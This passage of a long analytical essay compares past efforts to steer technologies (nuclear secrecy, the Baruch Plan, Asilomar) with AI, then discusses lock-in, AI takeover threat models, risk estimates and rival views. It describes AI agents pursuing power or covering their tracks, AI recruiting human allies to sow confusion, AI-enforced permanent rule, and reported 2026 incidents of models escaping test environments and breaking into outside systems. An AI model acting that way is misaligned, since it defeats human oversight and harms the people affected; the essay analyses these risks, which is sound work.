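The negotiations did not slow either country's bomb programme. The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959. This failure does not show that trying was a mistake, because an effort with even a 2% chance of preventing the nuclear arms race would have been well worth making, though it would usually have failed. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the episode is a single observation and that one large shock might have changed the outcome.

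It is less clear that the planners could have known their remedy would help. Oppenheimer's panel believed that the agency could treat nuclear fuel so that nobody could use it in a bomb, and then supply it to power plants around the world. Such treatment is technically impossible, so the plan might have spread the material it was meant to control. People who feared an arms race also drew very different conclusions. According to someone who heard him speak, the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the United States should attack the Soviet Union before it got the bomb.

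A report by Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis attributes the scientists' lack of influence over nuclear weapons to their position. Langosco (2022), reviewing it in *Linkpost*, is not fully convinced by its stronger claim that only decision-makers can reliably affect decisions, but agrees that outsiders need to understand the institutions they hope to influence well. Bush was an insider who, Wellerstein thinks, probably did more than anyone to get the Manhattan Project started, yet he also lobbied hard for international control without success.

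### Asilomar, 1974–75

In 1971 the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist who planned to join DNA from different organisms, using a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Pollack worried about putting such genes into bacteria that live in the human gut. Berg consulted others and put that part of the work on hold. By 1973 a new method had made it easy to combine DNA from any two organisms, and scientists at a conference voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to examine the risks. In July 1974 a committee under Berg called for a voluntary moratorium on some kinds of recombinant DNA experiment. Some biologists disagreed, but everyone complied, according to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace 2015).

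The following February, about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, to decide whether to resume the paused experiments. They agreed to resume under guidelines that required stricter precautions for riskier experiments and deferred the most dangerous ones. The precautions included sealed laboratories and strains of bacteria that supposedly could not survive in the wild. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which provided most of the funding for American biologists, made the guidelines a condition of its grants. Companies followed them voluntarily. Politicians were harder to satisfy. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes half a decade of hearings, draft bills and attempts to stop the research in court.

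The feared dangers turned out to be close to non-existent. The NIH relaxed its guidelines as evidence of safety came in, and by 2015 the guidelines placed few constraints on recombinant DNA research. Scientists still disagree about whether the participants should have known the risks were so low. Grace points out that the participants didn't have to think a disaster was likely, since even a small chance of a terrible one can justify precautions.

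The moratorium delayed some experiments by about seven months. A more lasting benefit was better laboratory safety in general. Researchers at the time handled viruses on open tables and sucked cultures into cotton-plugged pipettes by mouth. The conference also helped scientists avoid federal regulation, though it is unclear whether this was good for everyone else. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, thinks that concern about engineered organisms drew attention away from natural bioweapons, which were probably more dangerous.

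It is hard to say whether the guidelines would have prevented a real catastrophe. Grace gives the hypothetical example of organisms that escape about once a month and precautions that halve the chance. The precautions would prevent half the harm if the organism causes stomach aches, but would only delay the disaster by about a month if a single escape would devastate civilisation. The biologists might also have struggled to stop their research altogether, since they wanted to continue it. Berg and others noticed that people tended to think their own experiments were safe while worrying about everyone else's.

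The biologists did not act far in advance. Baltimore told Grace that the participants spent little time on dangers more than five years away, and she found no sign that anyone had foreseen the technology many years in advance. The organisers did well on foresight mainly because they needed to predict so little. They paused briefly, set rules that they expected to revise, and relaxed them when the fears proved unfounded.

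### What the successful efforts had in common

Szilard's plan failed in 1939, but a very similar one worked in 1940. By then the war had made physicists more willing to accept secrecy, and Breit had gone to the journal editors, who could block papers. The NIH had comparable power over biologists because it paid for their work. Baruch had no such body to turn to, because nobody had that kind of power over both the United States and the Soviet Union.

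The sacrifices also differed greatly. Breit promised to publish the withheld papers eventually, with the dates they were written. The biologists gave up some experiments for several months, and a law professor's talk at Asilomar about their liability for injuries made restraint look safer. Under Baruch's plan, each government would have had to give up something it considered vital to its survival.

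| | Secrecy, 1939–40 | Baruch Plan, 1946 | Asilomar, 1974–75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time | About six years before the first bomb | Three years before the first Soviet bomb | Almost none, as the experiments were ready to run |
| Who had to agree | A few laboratories and journals | Above all, two rival governments | One small scientific field |
| Verification | Easy to spot a published paper | Inspectors on Soviet territory | Grant conditions and peer pressure |
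| Commercial pressure | Some hopes for nuclear power | Low, as states controlled the technology | Low, though a few companies were interested |

### Where AI stands in 2026

AI has had a much longer lead time. In the talk *AGI Safety*, Adam Gleave notes that Alan Turing and Marvin Minsky, two founders of the field, worried about losing control of machines when the problem was still purely conceptual. When Grace wrote in 2015, most preparation for AI risk concerned dangers at least fifteen years away. Much of that lead is now gone. Like Szilard in 1934, the early thinkers did not know what kind of system their ideas would have to apply to, but researchers in 2026 can experiment on capable systems that people use every day. Garfinkel told Lempel and colleagues that gradual progress should help, because smaller failures would probably appear before catastrophic ones. But if AI greatly speeds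 up AI research, people may have little time to learn from those smaller failures.

Only a few companies, mostly American and Chinese, build the most capable AI systems. But competitors follow closely, and some developers release models that anyone can download. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that AI knowledge is much more public and international than nuclear knowledge was, and that the barriers to entry are lower. A pact among the leaders might therefore bring only a short delay, even if they all kept to it.

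Verifying limits on AI looks harder than verifying limits on nuclear weapons was. A nuclear test is difficult to hide, but data centres look much the same whatever they are running. Training the largest models requires huge numbers of specialised chips, though, which governments could try to count. Malo Bourgon, who leads MIRI, discussed on the podcast Clearer Thinking whether chip tracking, inspections, limits on training and an agreement between the United States and China could buy time. Such an agreement could run into the same problem as Baruch's plan, since inspectors who can tell what a company is training may also learn its secrets.

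AI differs most from the precedents in the commercial pressure it faces. Private companies with products to sell are leading its development. Berg believes that people lost interest in banning recombinant DNA research because of the prospect of commercial products. The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that competition would make a voluntary consensus like Asilomar's harder to reach today. However, companies followed the recombinant DNA guidelines more rigorously than most universities did, because they had more money for safety and strong incentives to comply. Commercial pressure may be a bigger obstacle to halting companies' main business than to precautions they can afford.

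### The cases that nobody remembers

All three cases are famous because somebody acted, so they are a poor guide to how often early action works. Grace says it is perhaps unsurprising that the Asilomar scientists achieved their immediate goals, because she was studying actions that people later singled out as important. Wellerstein suggests that a visionary may just be a crank who later turns out to be right, and Szilard's reputation owes much to the discovery of fission. Without it, his patent would have been another odd idea from the 1930s.

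Famous cases can make early warnings look more successful than they were. Suppose scientists raised 60 early alarms in the twentieth century, three became famous, and only one, among those three, led to a useful result. The success rate would look like one in three when it was really one in 60. Dangers that people foresaw but did nothing about also rarely become case studies. Grace asked Wellerstein whether he knew of other people who had predicted a problem many years ahead and done something useful about it. He recalled that at the end of the Second World War many people expected future wars to involve nuclear-tipped rockets, and that they did little about it except invest in the technology. The bias can also run the other way, because a researcher who quietly abandons a dangerous project may leave no trace.

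## How could AI make present choices last when earlier ones faded?

Competition and drift kept anyone from steering the spread of farming, and competition made industry hard to steer too. AI might remove both obstacles. Garfinkel explained in his 2020 question session that if progress is sudden and happens mostly in one place, one political community could become much stronger than all the others. It could then reject a useful but harmful technology without losing influence to a neighbour that adopted it, which no band of early farmers could do.

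Values might stop drifting if machines kept institutions going. Garfinkel finds it plausible that humans will eventually play almost no part in running things, though perhaps not as soon as machines can do nearly everything. A group with an outsized say in how those machines are designed and used might then have enormous influence over the long-run future. He expects values to be steadier in such a world, especially if competition has already ended.

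### Garfinkel's three routes

In the talk where he introduced his Englishman of 1780, Garfinkel also discussed three ways AI could have a lasting effect: instability, lock-in and accidents. He had doubts about all three.

AI could make the world less stable by raising the risk of a great war. It might shift power between countries, favour attackers over defenders, or change so fast that governments misjudge one another. Garfinkel thought these dangers deserved far more research, but nobody had done enough to know whether AI would be destabilising at all. He added that a war of middling size by historical standards might have little effect on the distant future, though he called this view somewhat callous. To matter from a longtermist view, the war would have to do permanent damage, for example by bringing down civilisation for good.

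Lock-in is the route most closely tied to competition and drift. The design of the US Constitution and the outcome of the Second World War have had effects for generations, and decisions about how to design or govern AI might have effects for even longer. But Garfinkel saw very few cases of long-term lock-in apart from the major religions, and even fewer in which people could have known beforehand what would be good. It is hard to predict which arrangements will still be good after the world around them has changed. He doubted that anyone would make truly irreversible decisions about AI soon, even if progress was fast.

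Garfinkel used "accidents" to mean safety failures bad enough to derail civilisation. In the standard story, a single system suddenly becomes far more capable than any human, its makers give it a simple goal such as producing paperclips, and it seizes the world's resources to pursue that goal. He found this hard to reconcile with real machine learning, in which developers direct a system with feedback while it gradually becomes more capable. Systems had also learned to recognise faces and fly helicopters, though nobody can specify exactly how to do either, so he didn't see why the difficulty of specifying human preferences should be fatal. Most of the published arguments for this risk came from one book and a handful of essays, largely written before deep learning changed the field.

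An accident of this kind would clearly have lasting effects if it killed everyone or left AI in charge. The main dispute is about how likely such an accident is, which depends on evidence about AI systems. Garfinkel bases his doubt about lock-in on history instead. If the forces that wore down past institutions also wear down future ones, even a country with total control of AI might shape only the next few centuries.

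### How an institution could last for millions of years

Karnofsky has argued that this could be the most important century in history, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* he named lock-in as one of the two weakest points of his case. He called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and had no in-depth report to back it up, only informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel. Riedel, Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman have since made the argument in detail in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023).

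They assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They argue that with AGI, a large majority of the world's economic and military powers could set up an institution that pursued a chosen goal for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions. The goal might be to keep civilisation democratic, to enforce a ban on certain weapons, or to ensure that people revere a particular religion.

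The founders would need to store their goal without losing any of it. Writing preserves goals poorly, since nobody can work out what the Bible's writers would have thought about dilemmas created by new technology. An AGI could spend a long time discussing unusual cases with the founders until it understood what they meant, and its developers could then save the whole mind as a file. If scientists learn to copy human brains into computers, later generations could consult the founders themselves.

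Computer files decay, but error correction can fix the damage cheaply. The simplest method is to keep several copies and go with the majority. Suppose each copy of a yes-or-no entry has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The majority of three copies is then wrong about three times in 10,000, and the majority of five about once in 100,000. If all five were in one building, a meteorite could destroy them together, so the institution would also have to keep copies around the world and replace any it lost.

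Someone also has to act on the stored goal. Human officials want other things too, such as status and survival. AGI systems could do every essential job in their place, if designers knew how to give them the intended goal. Nobody can yet do this reliably, but Finnveden and colleagues think that lock-in requires solving only a fairly easy version of the problem. Human-level systems would be enough, and they could be slower and more expensive than less trustworthy AI, because an institution that already dominated the world could ban the competition. Their values could even differ a little from the founders', since the founders might still prefer these systems to many future generations of humans.

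Systems that start with the right goal might still drift from it. People's values change with hunger, age, social pressure and new arguments, and an AGI would also have to keep learning to do its job. Error correction can't prevent this, because a program can run perfectly and still reach a new conclusion. But the institution could start a fresh copy of the original system for every important decision. It could give several copies the same evidence in different orders, and treat any disagreement as a sign that something irrelevant had influenced them. It could also have copies that had learned little supervise copies that had learned a lot, and reset systems with routine jobs to a tested state as often as it liked. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton instead of interpreting what they wrote. A very cautious institution could also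 suppress philosophy, or halt technological progress altogether, so that nothing came up that its founders hadn't considered.

Outsiders and rebels have ended many regimes whose leaders never changed their minds. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years because Germany lost a war. Japan had almost entirely suppressed guns until an American fleet arrived in 1853 and the Japanese government decided to rearm. An institution that governed the whole world would have no foreign rivals. Rebels often succeed because soldiers or police join them or stand aside, but loyal machines would do neither. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks that the death of leaders was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China, but software doesn't age. Ageing may matter little, however, since an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator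 would stay in power only about four years longer without it.

The institution could also afford to watch everybody. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that computing power comparable to a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent in 2022, and they expect the price to fall a long way. Natural disasters would pose little threat, because asteroids and supervolcanoes endanger humanity mainly by blocking the sunlight that crops need, and machines could run on nuclear power. Finnveden and colleagues worry more about cyberattacks, since a hack might do worse damage where power is centralised. Another threat is an alien civilisation, which could be stronger than anything on Earth, though they think humanity probably won't see one for billions of years.

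The argument is weakest on AI's goals. Finnveden and colleagues know of no convincing objection to total stability, but they admit they can't identify and rule out every source of drift. They are most confident about a civilisation that stays on Earth for millions of years, because it could survive while stagnating completely. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable even for a trillion years.

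Finnveden and colleagues also stress that they are arguing only that such an institution is feasible, not predicting that it will exist. Perhaps almost nobody would build an institution whose goal they could never change. Perhaps most people would come to want similar things after enough reflection, so it would matter much less who set the institution up. The argument also assumes an institution that already dominates the world, and Finnveden and colleagues consider agreement between rival powers a much bigger obstacle than cost. The Baruch Plan failed for lack of such agreement. If their argument is right, though, the short lives of past governments are weak evidence about future ones, because AI could remove most of what brought those governments down.

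### Control by AI and control by people

If nobody learns to give AGI the intended goal, the argument for durable institutions fails. Finnveden and colleagues think the world would still be unlikely to carry on as before, with governments and values coming and going. If developers keep building more numerous and more capable systems without learning to control them, misaligned AI will probably end up ruling the world.

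Governments might instead stop the development of more capable AI, or developers might align it well enough to prevent a takeover but not well enough for anyone to trust it for a million years. Finnveden and colleagues also leave open whether AI systems could keep their own goals stable after taking over. If alignment had proved too hard for humans, those systems might also struggle to align their successors. But people could remain out of power permanently even if the AI systems' goals kept changing.

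An AI takeover needs less stability to have lasting effects than control by a group of humans does. A dictator who wants his values to last for a million years has to preserve them, whereas a takeover has lasting effects as long as humans never regain power. The two dangers also have different remedies, and progress against one can increase the other. Making AI perfectly obedient would help prevent a takeover, but it would also mean that a dictator with such AI no longer needs willing soldiers.

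*Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill's Forethought essay on effects that "wash out", is mostly about lasting control by people. He thinks an AGI-enforced constitution could work even without a world government. Two countries could agree on a treaty, design their military and police AI to obey it, and inspect each other's systems. Rulers could also live indefinitely. MacAskill suggests that if Stalin had been able to copy his mind, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Future rulers might not need surveillance, because they could design a population that sincerely supported them. A religious zealot could edit his own mind so that no evidence could shake his faith. If star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever settles them first could keep them for as long as they liked.

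Concentrated power does not have to be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment must explain why the available ways of correcting it would fail. MacAskill's examples provide part of that explanation, since they address the deaths, mutinies and changes of heart that have ended past tyrannies. He also thinks a ruler wouldn't need all these technologies at the start. A government that was secure for 10 years could use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40, a process he calls "lock-in escape velocity". If it had a 10% chance of losing power in each period, it would still have about a 35% chance of getting through ten of these doubling periods, which together would last more than 10,000 years.

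MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future, meaning how widely the possible outcomes are spread, will fall by about a third this century. He expects most of this fall to come from things other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI. Suppose, for illustration, that the future will be either wonderful or worthless, and that both look equally likely today. If events this century shift the odds to about 79 to 21, in either direction, variance falls by a third. So on his estimate, a good deal would remain open in 2100. The figure is a personal judgement, and it measures how much events will settle, which may be more than anyone can influence.

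### How quickly effects fade

Suppose that in any given year there is a chance r that something undoes a change. The chance that the change survives for t years is (1 − r)^t, which is very close to e^(−rt) when r is small. Adding up the chances for every year gives its average duration:

1 + (1 − r) + (1 − r)² + … = 1/r

If r is 1%, the change lasts 100 years on average and has about a one in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand. If r is one in a million, it lasts a million years on average and has a 99.9% chance of lasting a thousand. If both changes produce the same value per year, the second is worth 10,000 times as much as the first. A political institution with a half-life of 200 years has an r of about 0.35%, so it would need to become thousands of times more durable for its r to fall to one in a million.

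Tarsney builds a rate like this into his comparison of public health with pandemic research. He counts the benefit of spending $1 million on public health as one unit. He assumes that $1 million spent on research raises the chance that civilisation survives the next thousand years by only 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, a deliberately pessimistic figure. If humanity then stays on Earth and produces as much value each year as it does now, about 600,000 units, the expected value of the research is roughly

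2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 600,000 / r = 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ / r

This holds as long as the effect fades well before the Earth becomes uninhabitable, which he assumes will happen in 500 million years. In his other model, humanity begins to settle the stars a thousand years from now and spreads at a tenth of the speed of light. The volume it occupies then grows with the cube of time, so a low r matters far more.

| Yearly chance that something undoes the effect | Average duration | Value of the research if humanity stays on Earth | Value of the research if humanity settles other stars |
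|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 years | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 years | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in a million | 1 million years | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 100 million years | 1.2 | 450 billion |

Public health is worth 1 in every row. If humanity stays on Earth, the research is worth more than public health only when r is below about one in 80 million. Under less pessimistic assumptions, where $1 million cuts the risk by one in ten billion and life on Earth becomes a hundred times as valuable as it is today, the research is worth more whenever r is below 0.6%.

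Preventing a bad outcome makes a lasting difference only if that outcome would have persisted. Tarsney would count preventing human extinction as making less of a difference if another intelligent species would eventually have taken humanity's place. MacAskill thinks that if humans went extinct but most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not build a civilisation while the Earth was still habitable. An AI takeover might be harder to reverse, because the AI systems would still be there to stop anyone from reversing it.

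Nobody can measure r directly, but *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) estimates something similar, the yearly chance that the world changes so much that historical trends no longer apply. Forecasts from a tournament on existential risk imply a chance between 0.05% and 0.7%. At 0.2%, there is about a 50% chance of no such change in the next 350 years. The paper uses 2%, partly because the forecasts covered only catastrophes and explosive economic growth, and the world could also change in other ways.

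The case for lock-in implies that r will not stay constant. It may be high until lock-in and very low afterwards. If r is 2% a year before lock-in and one in a million a year afterwards, a change made 50 years before lock-in has a 36% chance of surviving until then and lasts about 364,000 years on average. A change made 250 years before lock-in lasts about 6,500 years on average, and one made 500 years before lasts about 90 years.

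On these invented numbers, people living shortly before lock-in have far more leverage than Garfinkel's Englishman, but he has some too. MacAskill suggests that the American founders may yet turn out to have steered the very long run. That would require the United States to win the race to superintelligent AI, and the institutions that AI then enforced to rest on the founders' liberal ideas, none of which the founders could have foreseen. Lock-in could therefore multiply the effects of much more than AI safety work, since anyone who changes a law or a moral attitude shortly beforehand might see that change preserved.

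### What if nobody gets far ahead?

Garfinkel's account of how competition could end depends on one group getting far ahead of the rest, which he finds harder to imagine the more smoothly AI progresses. The leading companies have been close together. In *Common AI Narratives are Wrong*, Ramez Naam counted 14 changes in the top model on benchmarks over the previous twelve months, with four companies holding the lead at different times. He sees no obvious lasting advantage for any country either.

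Naam has also questioned whether machines that improve machines would lead to runaway growth. He pointed out in 2010 that Intel's growth had slowed as it became larger, even though it used its own faster chips to design still faster ones. The philosopher Magnus Vinding makes a similar argument in *Reflections on Intelligence*. He expects that if a million times as many agents suddenly began writing better software, shortages of hardware and energy would soon hold them back.

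The leading AI company changes often, which shows that the companies are close now, but they may not stay close. MacAskill thinks that if AI speeds up AI research enough, even a small lead could soon become decisive. And even with fierce competition between companies, one country could dominate the world if the best companies are all there.

Widely spread power would not rule out an AI takeover. If there were many advanced AI systems and most were badly misaligned, Garfinkel wouldn't count on them to keep each other in check. He compares people in that situation to endangered gorillas, who shouldn't count on warring human communities to balance each other out.

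Values could also become fixed without a ruler to impose them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models a loop in which institutions influence users, users influence AI, and AI influences institutions. In the model, this feedback makes values change more and more slowly. In networks where a few members have most of the connections, values that become fixed among those members have an outsized effect on everyone else. But values that change more slowly could still change a great deal over a million years.

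Some of the technologies on MacAskill's list could make values less stable. People who can edit their own minds might experiment with them, and beings designed from scratch could change much faster than any species evolves. Groups that froze their beliefs might then lose out to groups that kept adapting, which would bring back the competition that lock-in was supposed to end. Finnveden and colleagues think an already dominant institution would be safe from this, because no rival's values would give it a big enough advantage to catch up. They also suggest that well-aligned AGI might pursue any goal with equal skill, so few values would be a handicap. Neither point is very reassuring about an earlier period, when several groups still compete and their AI is only roughly aligned.

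Someone who expects power to be spread out might still work on scenarios where it is concentrated. Vinding (2022), in *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, describes this as a wager. If one system will control everything, influencing that system could do far more good than spreading the same effort over countless systems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance of a single winner and influencing it would be worth 100 units. In the other 90% of cases, the same effort spent preparing for scattered power would be worth 2 units. The wager then has an expected value of 10 units, against 1.8 for preparing for scattered power.

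Vinding, who thinks distributed growth is considerably more likely, doubts the wager for two reasons. First, anyone who wants to influence the winning system may have to identify it in advance. If it could equally well come from any of ten projects, and a person can influence only one, the wager's expected value falls from 10 units to 1. Second, laws, institutions and shared values can affect many systems at once. If improving them would be worth 10 units in a world of distributed power, that work has an expected value of 9. But some safety work doesn't require picking a winner, because every developer can use a published technique.

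He also argues that lock-in could follow slow growth over decades or centuries. People might then have a better chance of success and a lower risk of accidental harm, so he favours building up money, knowledge and good institutions alongside work on AI. But a long wait also gives the effects of today's work more time to fade. If each effort's effects had a 2% chance of disappearing each year, only about one effort in eight would still matter after a century. Savings and institutions can fade too, so waiting works best with resources that are unusually durable.

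Preventing concentrated power may still be the easier goal for someone who wants to know that they are helping. In a comment on *Here Are The Pathways*, a post about routes to lock-in, a researcher agrees that widely spread power can also lead to bad outcomes and that good concentrations of power are hard to describe. The researcher focuses on preventing the worst outcomes because they are somewhat easier to identify. This partly answers Garfinkel's worry that nobody can tell what would be good to lock in, since a person can try to stop one man from controlling every army without knowing which constitution should last for a million years. Finnveden and colleagues also suggest that an institution could resist all changes except those its founders endorse, such as the results of democratic votes.

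## How likely is AI takeover, and can work now change the odds?

Work to prevent an AI takeover has leverage only if a takeover might happen and the work makes it less likely. Let P be the probability of takeover without a given project, and f the fraction of that probability that the project removes. The project then lowers the risk by P × f. If P is 10% and the project removes a thousandth of it, the risk falls by 0.01 percentage points. Someone who uses the same f but puts P at 1% will think the project lowers the risk by a tenth as much.

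P and f both depend on how hard it is to align advanced AI. If it is easy, companies will probably manage it without help, so P is low. If it is nearly impossible, P is high but f is close to zero. Extra work does the most good somewhere in between. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), published under the name evhub, he illustrates the range of opinion with a graph by his colleague Chris Olah, on which the difficulty of AI safety runs from trivial to impossible, with the steam engine and the Apollo programme in between. Hubinger thinks most current models are pretty well aligned, but he remains very worried about future ones.

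### The argument for takeover

Paul Christiano runs the Alignment Research Center, helped invent the standard way of training chatbots from human feedback, and joined OpenAI's nonprofit board in September 2026. In lectures in Toronto that November, he said that anyone trying to stop the AI systems after a takeover would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military, according to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026).

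MIRI's researchers expect human extinction if anyone builds AI far more capable than people with anything like current methods. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, set out their reasons, and Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, gives a similar argument with more detail about training. Together they come to roughly this:

1. AI becomes much more capable than people. Human ability is no ceiling. In Go, programs went in a year from never beating even the weakest professionals to never losing to the best.
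2. Such AI pursues goals. A system that can finish long and difficult projects has to keep working towards an outcome when it meets obstacles.
3. The goals are the wrong ones. Developers train AI agents with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. An agent may end up pursuing something that merely tends to go along with the score, and gaining power or covering its tracks could help it do so.
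4. People can't stop it. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports Christiano's suggestion that AI could recruit human allies and leave the public unsure whether AI, a company or the government was causing the trouble.

Each of the four steps depends on the ones before it, so their probabilities multiply. Giving every step a 50% chance results in a total of about 6%, while 80% results in 41% and 90% in 66%. Moderate disagreements about each step can therefore produce very different totals. The multiplication also leaves out any route to takeover that isn't on the list.

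### Have Garfinkel's criticisms held up?

In 2018, Garfinkel doubted that a single AI system would make a sudden leap, and he recommended Christiano's writing against the idea. No system has made such a leap, but Christiano now thinks a rapid acceleration in AI progress could come very soon. AI that fully automated AI research could improve its own training, and the improved AI could then do more and better research. If this loop is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and shortages of computing power, he thinks six months could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind modern language models. He calls the evidence very uncertain.

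It's also unclear how close AI is to automating research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the capabilities and dangers of AI systems, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). By contrast, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research, in which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers the agents wrote.

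Modern language models fall between the standard story, in which a system gets its goal after becoming capable, and the gradual training that Garfinkel contrasted with it. Developers first train them to predict enormous amounts of text, which gives them much of their ability, and then train them to act as a helpful assistant. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) suspect that when a model faces a situation its safety training didn't cover, it falls back on what it learned from text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. In one of their tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

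His point that machines can learn behaviour nobody can specify exactly has held up better. Language models can discuss human preferences in great detail, so AI no longer seems likely to cause a disaster by misunderstanding what people mean by "make paperclips". The worry now is that a model may understand what people want and do something else.

Garfinkel's interview with Lempel and colleagues raised the hope that people could learn from small failures, and such failures have since happened. In 2025 Anthropic had seen AI agents misbehave badly in simulations but knew of no such case in real use. In July 2026, research models at OpenAI escaped from a test environment and broke into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August to strengthen its defences, according to *阿莫迪让AI自己“长”出道德，终于见效了？* (2026), an article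 from the Chinese business and technology site Huxiu. In September another model got limited internet access through a misconfigured server, and OpenAI cancelled a planned release.

People can learn only from failures they notice. In four other incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during tests that should have had no internet connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of them. The fourth happened in January, but nobody identified it until August because the search had missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

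Garfinkel also warned in 2018 about "justification drift", in which a community stays interested in AI while its reasons keep changing. The reasons have changed a good deal. But he was asking for arguments that fit real machine learning, and Christiano's argument from reinforcement learning fits it much better than the paperclip story did.

### Estimates of the risk

In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Some were asked how likely AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and their median answer was 5%. Others were asked how likely human inability to control advanced AI was to cause the same outcome, and their median answer was 10%. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause that outcome,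 so the second probability can't be higher than the first. The wording of the question apparently had a large effect on the answers.

Several prominent researchers have since given higher figures. Franzen (2026) reports Hubinger's estimate in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* but disagrees with it, because he worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill each other. Christiano gave one of his figures in an interview with Patel, *Paul Christiano* (2026). Bensinger and colleagues quote two estimates from Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks.

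| Who | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, September 2026 | Irreversible loss of control | One year | 4% |
| Christiano, September 2026 | Irreversible loss of control | Three years | 15% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | One year | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover, if development goes as fast as possible | Three years | About 50% |
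| Hubinger, September 2026 | Human extinction caused by AI | Ten years | Over 10% |
| Hinton, undated | AI wipes out humanity | 20 years | 10% |
| Hinton, April 2024 | "Existential threat" from AI | None given | Over 50% |

Christiano's one-year estimate more than doubled in about two months. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, writes that Christiano changed his view partly because OpenAI and Anthropic systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. Christiano told Patel there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless development slowed, and stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen. In September he had warned that his numbers were subjective beliefs, not the output of a model that could give precise or stable estimates.

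In a forum post, Garfinkel explains why such estimates vary so much. Climate scientists have validated models and a historical record, while people who study takeover have only loose analogies and observations of systems that may differ greatly from future ones. With so little evidence, people stay close to their starting estimates. Some start near 50% and want evidence that AI won't kill everyone, while others, including Garfinkel, start low and want evidence that it will.

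He thinks it can still be reasonable to worry. Suppose someone puts the risk at 10% and thinks there is a 90% chance that understanding it better would lower their estimate to 1%. For the possible estimates to average 10%, there must be a 10% chance that their estimate would rise to 91%. That person expects to learn that the danger was small, but is right to take it seriously in the meantime.

### AI as normal technology

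The best-known rival view comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They argue that AI is a tool which people can and should keep under control, and that this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. A normal technology can still be important, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal. New methods have to become products, which people and organisations then have to adopt. Each stage has its own speed limit, so they expect AI to take decades to transform the economy and society. They also expect more and more of people's work to consist of controlling AI. They consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent.

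They compare their position to that of someone at the start of the first Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have thought about how to prepare for an industrial world but would have wasted their time trying to predict electricity or computers. This makes them a little more hopeful than Garfinkel about what his Englishman of 1780 could have done, at least over the next stage of a technology.

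In November 2026 they and Rishi Bommasani announced a research organisation, STABL, to work on these questions. Kapoor and colleagues now say they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They still hold that human and organisational change will set the pace. They want a "broad portfolio of defenses" that includes alignment but centres on resilience, which they call the most neglected part. Because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, they also want defences that don't depend on aligning those models or on keeping them from people who would misuse them.

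If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, safety work has less leverage than Christiano thinks. P would be lower, so alignment research would have less to prevent. Slow adoption would give institutions time to correct mistakes, so the effects of early choices about AI would probably fade, as they did with earlier technologies. Some safety work could also do harm, since they argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. An altruist who agreed with them would do more good by working on resilience or measuring how fast AI is progressing.

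But someone who finds this view likely still has to consider that it may be wrong. Suppose there is an 80% chance that it is right and takeover is practically impossible, and a 20% chance that it is wrong and the risk of takeover is 10%. The overall risk is then 2%, and alignment research has a fifth of the leverage it would have if the view were certainly wrong.

The 2026 incidents fit both views. Anthropic's four cases all began with a misconfigured connection, which ordinary engineers can fix. But a tool that people reliably controlled would not have broken into a stranger's computers just because a connection was misconfigured.

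### Can training make AI safer?

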